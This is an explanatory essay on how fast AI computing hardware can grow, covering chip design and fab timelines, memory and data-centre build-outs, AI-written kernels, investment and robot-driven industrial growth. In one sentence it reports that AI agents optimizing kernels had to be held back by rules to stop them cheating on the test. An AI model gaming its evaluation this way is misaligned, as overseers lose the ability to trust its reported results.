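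Better designs also take time to raise total computing power because they improve only new chips. The world's AI computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year, so for every 100 units in service in January, factories add 160 by December. If a new design doubled the speed of every chip made from the first day of the year, factories would add 320. The total would then be 420 instead of 260, or about 60% more.

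### From design to use

OpenAI says that its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs trained models, took nine months to go from concept to tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the factory. This usually takes two to three years for a high-performance chip, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months for Jalapeño, starting from the hiring of the team in mid-2024.

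Jalapeño's design was finished and sent to the factory, a step called tape-out, in November 2025, and engineers seem to have had working chips about six months later. By August 2026 the factory was making an improved version. OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues report that most of the chips will not come out until the end of 2027, about 25 months after tape-out. Using AI to design the chip faster would not have shortened those 25 months, because they began after the design was finished.

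The table compares the main steps in adding hardware.

| Step | Recent time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 9 to 16 months for Jalapeño, usually 2 to 3 years | mostly thinking and simulation |
| Making and testing it, then reaching high output | about 2 years for Jalapeño | factory work, testing and limited capacity |
| Upgrading an existing chip factory | about 2 years | delivery and tuning of machines |
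| Building a new chip factory | 3 to 5 years | construction, machines and tuning |
| Building a plant to package fast memory | about 3 years | construction and machines |
| Building a data centre | under 2 years | construction |
| Connecting it to the American grid | 4 years on average | power lines, power plants and approvals |

TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan*, 2026). After construction, engineers check that the air in the clean room is stable, move in the machines and spend months getting them to work together.

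Chipmaking machines can take longer to arrive than it takes to adapt the factory building for them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) puts the wait for ASML's equipment at 12 to 18 months, so even a major upgrade of an existing factory takes about two years.

Some of the delay in building chip factories has little to do with physics. The engineering company Exyte says that a factory takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock. TSMC took nearly five years to get its first Arizona factory into production, partly because of labour problems, and hopes to build later ones there in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building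 in the US*. AI could probably help with planning, permits and tuning machines, but Taiwan already does these things well, so there is less to improve there.

Fast memory will take at least as long as new logic chips. SK Hynix, the largest maker, began building a packaging plant in Indiana in August 2026. It expects to open the clean room in the second half of 2028 and start volume production in the third quarter of 2029 (The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*). The first clean room in a newly approved set of Korean factories should start production in June 2029 at the earliest (Engadget's *SK Hynix pledges $38 billion*).

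SK Hynix has also brought forward its plans for a cluster of factories at Yongin in South Korea by 12 years. The company told reporters that even this will not meet projected demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Its chief executive expects the shortage to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage, but it is also investing tens of billions of dollars of its own money based on the forecast.

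Data centres are faster to build. In most of the United States, building the shell takes 18 to 24 months, but the average wait for power is four years, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). The largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, partly because some developers generate their own electricity. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for example, relies heavily on gas turbines at the site while its grid connection lags behind. The first Colossus took only 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years for a data centre of its size. A determined developer can therefore build a data centre much faster than usual, but it still needs chips.

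### What AI already does for chips

AI already helps with the parts of chip design that a computer can score automatically. Google's AlphaChip has arranged the circuit blocks on three generations of its TPU chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, AI-assisted designs for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip improved on human ones by 56% for one multiplier circuit, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds four-bit numbers, and 10% for one that keeps running totals. The area of the units that multiply matrices shrank by 10%. These gains apply to parts of the chip, so the whole chip improved by less. OpenAI has not said that AI invented the overall design.

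Researchers at Berkeley used an AI system called ArchAgent to search for new rules for managing a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds data it is likely to need again. In two days the system found a rule that made a set of Google's programs run 5.3% faster than the best earlier rule did. On a test that researchers had already studied intensively, it gained only another 0.9% in 18 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, says the work still needs a lot of human guidance.

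Two people wrote the specification for Redwood, a chip from the start-up Architect Labs, and the company says AI then designed and checked the circuits in less than two weeks. No factory has made the chip, so the design runs on reprogrammable hardware, and its claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over a small Nvidia computer is a projection. Companies that sell chip-design software also report large time savings from AI, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that all these figures came from the sellers or their customers and often measured different things.

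AI can speed up existing chips much sooner by improving their kernels. A kernel is a short program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and it has to suit the chip closely to run fast. Better kernels belong to the software loop, but they have the same effect as adding chips and don't require a factory.

OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), AI agents beat the kernels in FlashInfer, a widely used library, without any human-written kernel code. People still had to redirect the agents when they got stuck and set rules to stop them from cheating on the test.

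A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the work. As *AutoKernel* (2026) explains, making a kernel 1.5 times as fast makes the whole model 1.25 times as fast if that kernel takes 60% of the running time. If the kernel takes 5%, the same speedup makes the whole model less than 2% faster.

Kernels that work separately can also fail when combined. *FastKernels* (2026) compared AI-written kernels with ones companies use in production. Four agents wrote kernels that were on average 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast. But when the largest pieces of code had to run on the agents' own smaller kernels, 26 of 71 pieces that had passed when tested separately gave wrong results. In one image-recognition program, a 30-fold speedup shrank to sevenfold.

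The chip hardware limits these gains. Chips running Kimi already reach about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, so perfect kernels could make Kimi at most about 1.5 times as fast where arithmetic is the limit and 3.3 times as fast where memory bandwidth is. That would be valuable, but one year of growth in the world's chip supply provides about the same gain.

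### How revenue pays for chips

One feedback loop between AI and hardware already works without AI doing any research. Better models attract more customers, and the revenue pays for more chips to train and run the next models. OpenAI (2026) calls this a flywheel and expects Jalapeño to strengthen it by making each answer cheaper to produce.

Investors currently have to help fund this loop, because AI companies spend more on growth than they earn. Suppose the industry spends $100 billion on chips this year. For the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold next year, as it has recently, spending must rise to about $170 billion, since each dollar will also buy about 1.5 times as much computing power. If sales leave $120 billion to reinvest, investors must provide the other $50 billion. Without that money, the computing power sold would grow only 1.8-fold.

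Investment in AI data centres and their equipment is already large enough to matter to the wider economy. It rose to 1.4% of American output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. TSMC says its planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. But when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, chipmakers and investors did not take the figure seriously.

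Chip factories carry the greatest financial risk because they take longest to pay off. A company that orders one in 2026 has to guess how many chips customers will want around 2030. If AI revenue disappoints before then, the factory may open during a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk for fast memory. Fear of a glut can make manufacturers build too little even while chips are scarce. A convincing demonstration of an AI that could do a researcher's job would probably persuade them to spend more, but it would not make the factories open sooner.

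### A brake or a pause?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these delays would slow expansion. Renting a few hundred chips took almost no time, buying tens of thousands took about half a year, and building a very large data centre took two to three years. A single developer spending $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute added about a year to the wait.

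The wait matters because investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold expansion at once. They would rather fund a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. If each step takes two years, compute grows 3.2-fold a year. If it takes three years, compute grows 2.2-fold a year, and if it takes four and a half, 1.7-fold. Epoch AI estimated that a trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implied.

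So far, developers have slowed less than this argument suggests. The capacity of the largest data centre has kept doubling every seven months, partly because companies sign contracts for the next site before they know what the last one will earn. But the sites now under construction imply slower growth, and SK Hynix's dates fit the idea that new factories have become the bottleneck. Renting even a few hundred chips became difficult in 2026.

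Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects industry's slow growth to end once AI can do all human work. Today, a country that builds more factories soon runs out of people to work in them. If robots could do that work, factories could produce the robots as well as the machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast such an economy could reproduce itself. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays.

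Doubling every year would be revolutionary for steel or housing, but the total computing power of AI chips already grows 2.6-fold a year. If the number of chips doubled every year and performance per dollar kept improving 1.5-fold, computing power would grow about threefold a year, only slightly faster than now. AI hardware grows so quickly because a rising share of the world's factories, electricity and money is going into it. Robots would mainly allow that pace to continue once no more resources could be diverted from other industries.

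Binder's rate also applies only after the automated economy exists. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robots are also scarce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The current supply of precision gears for the joints would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. The 2030 projection assumes that people manage the expansion and excludes robots that build robots, which would speed up the later stages.

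The growth would continue at first even if robots could not do a few jobs. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Special machines are a harder problem, because more robots would not mean more advanced chips without ASML's lithography machines. Data on 402 industries cannot show whether ASML could double its output of these machines in a year.

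Both sides expect hardware to keep expanding even while software progress is stalled. At the present rate of 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 39-fold in four years, even if AI did nothing to help. At the 1.7-fold rate that Epoch AI's longest delay implies, it would grow about eightfold. Either increase would allow many more experiments, but the delay could leave quarterly sales of computing power at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be after four years.

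Forethought describes a "bumpy" course of this kind, in which software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops start gradually before becoming extremely fast. In a quicker version, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the hardware delays before progress visibly slows. As evidence that physics allows very fast production, Davidson and his co-authors note that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days. They accept that a fly's brain, unlike a chip, cannot run any program its owner chooses, and that machines might need longer to make something as flexible as a chip. With today's factories, producing chips from improved designs would still take months and building new plants would take years, so the quicker version depends on AI inventing a much faster way to make hardware.
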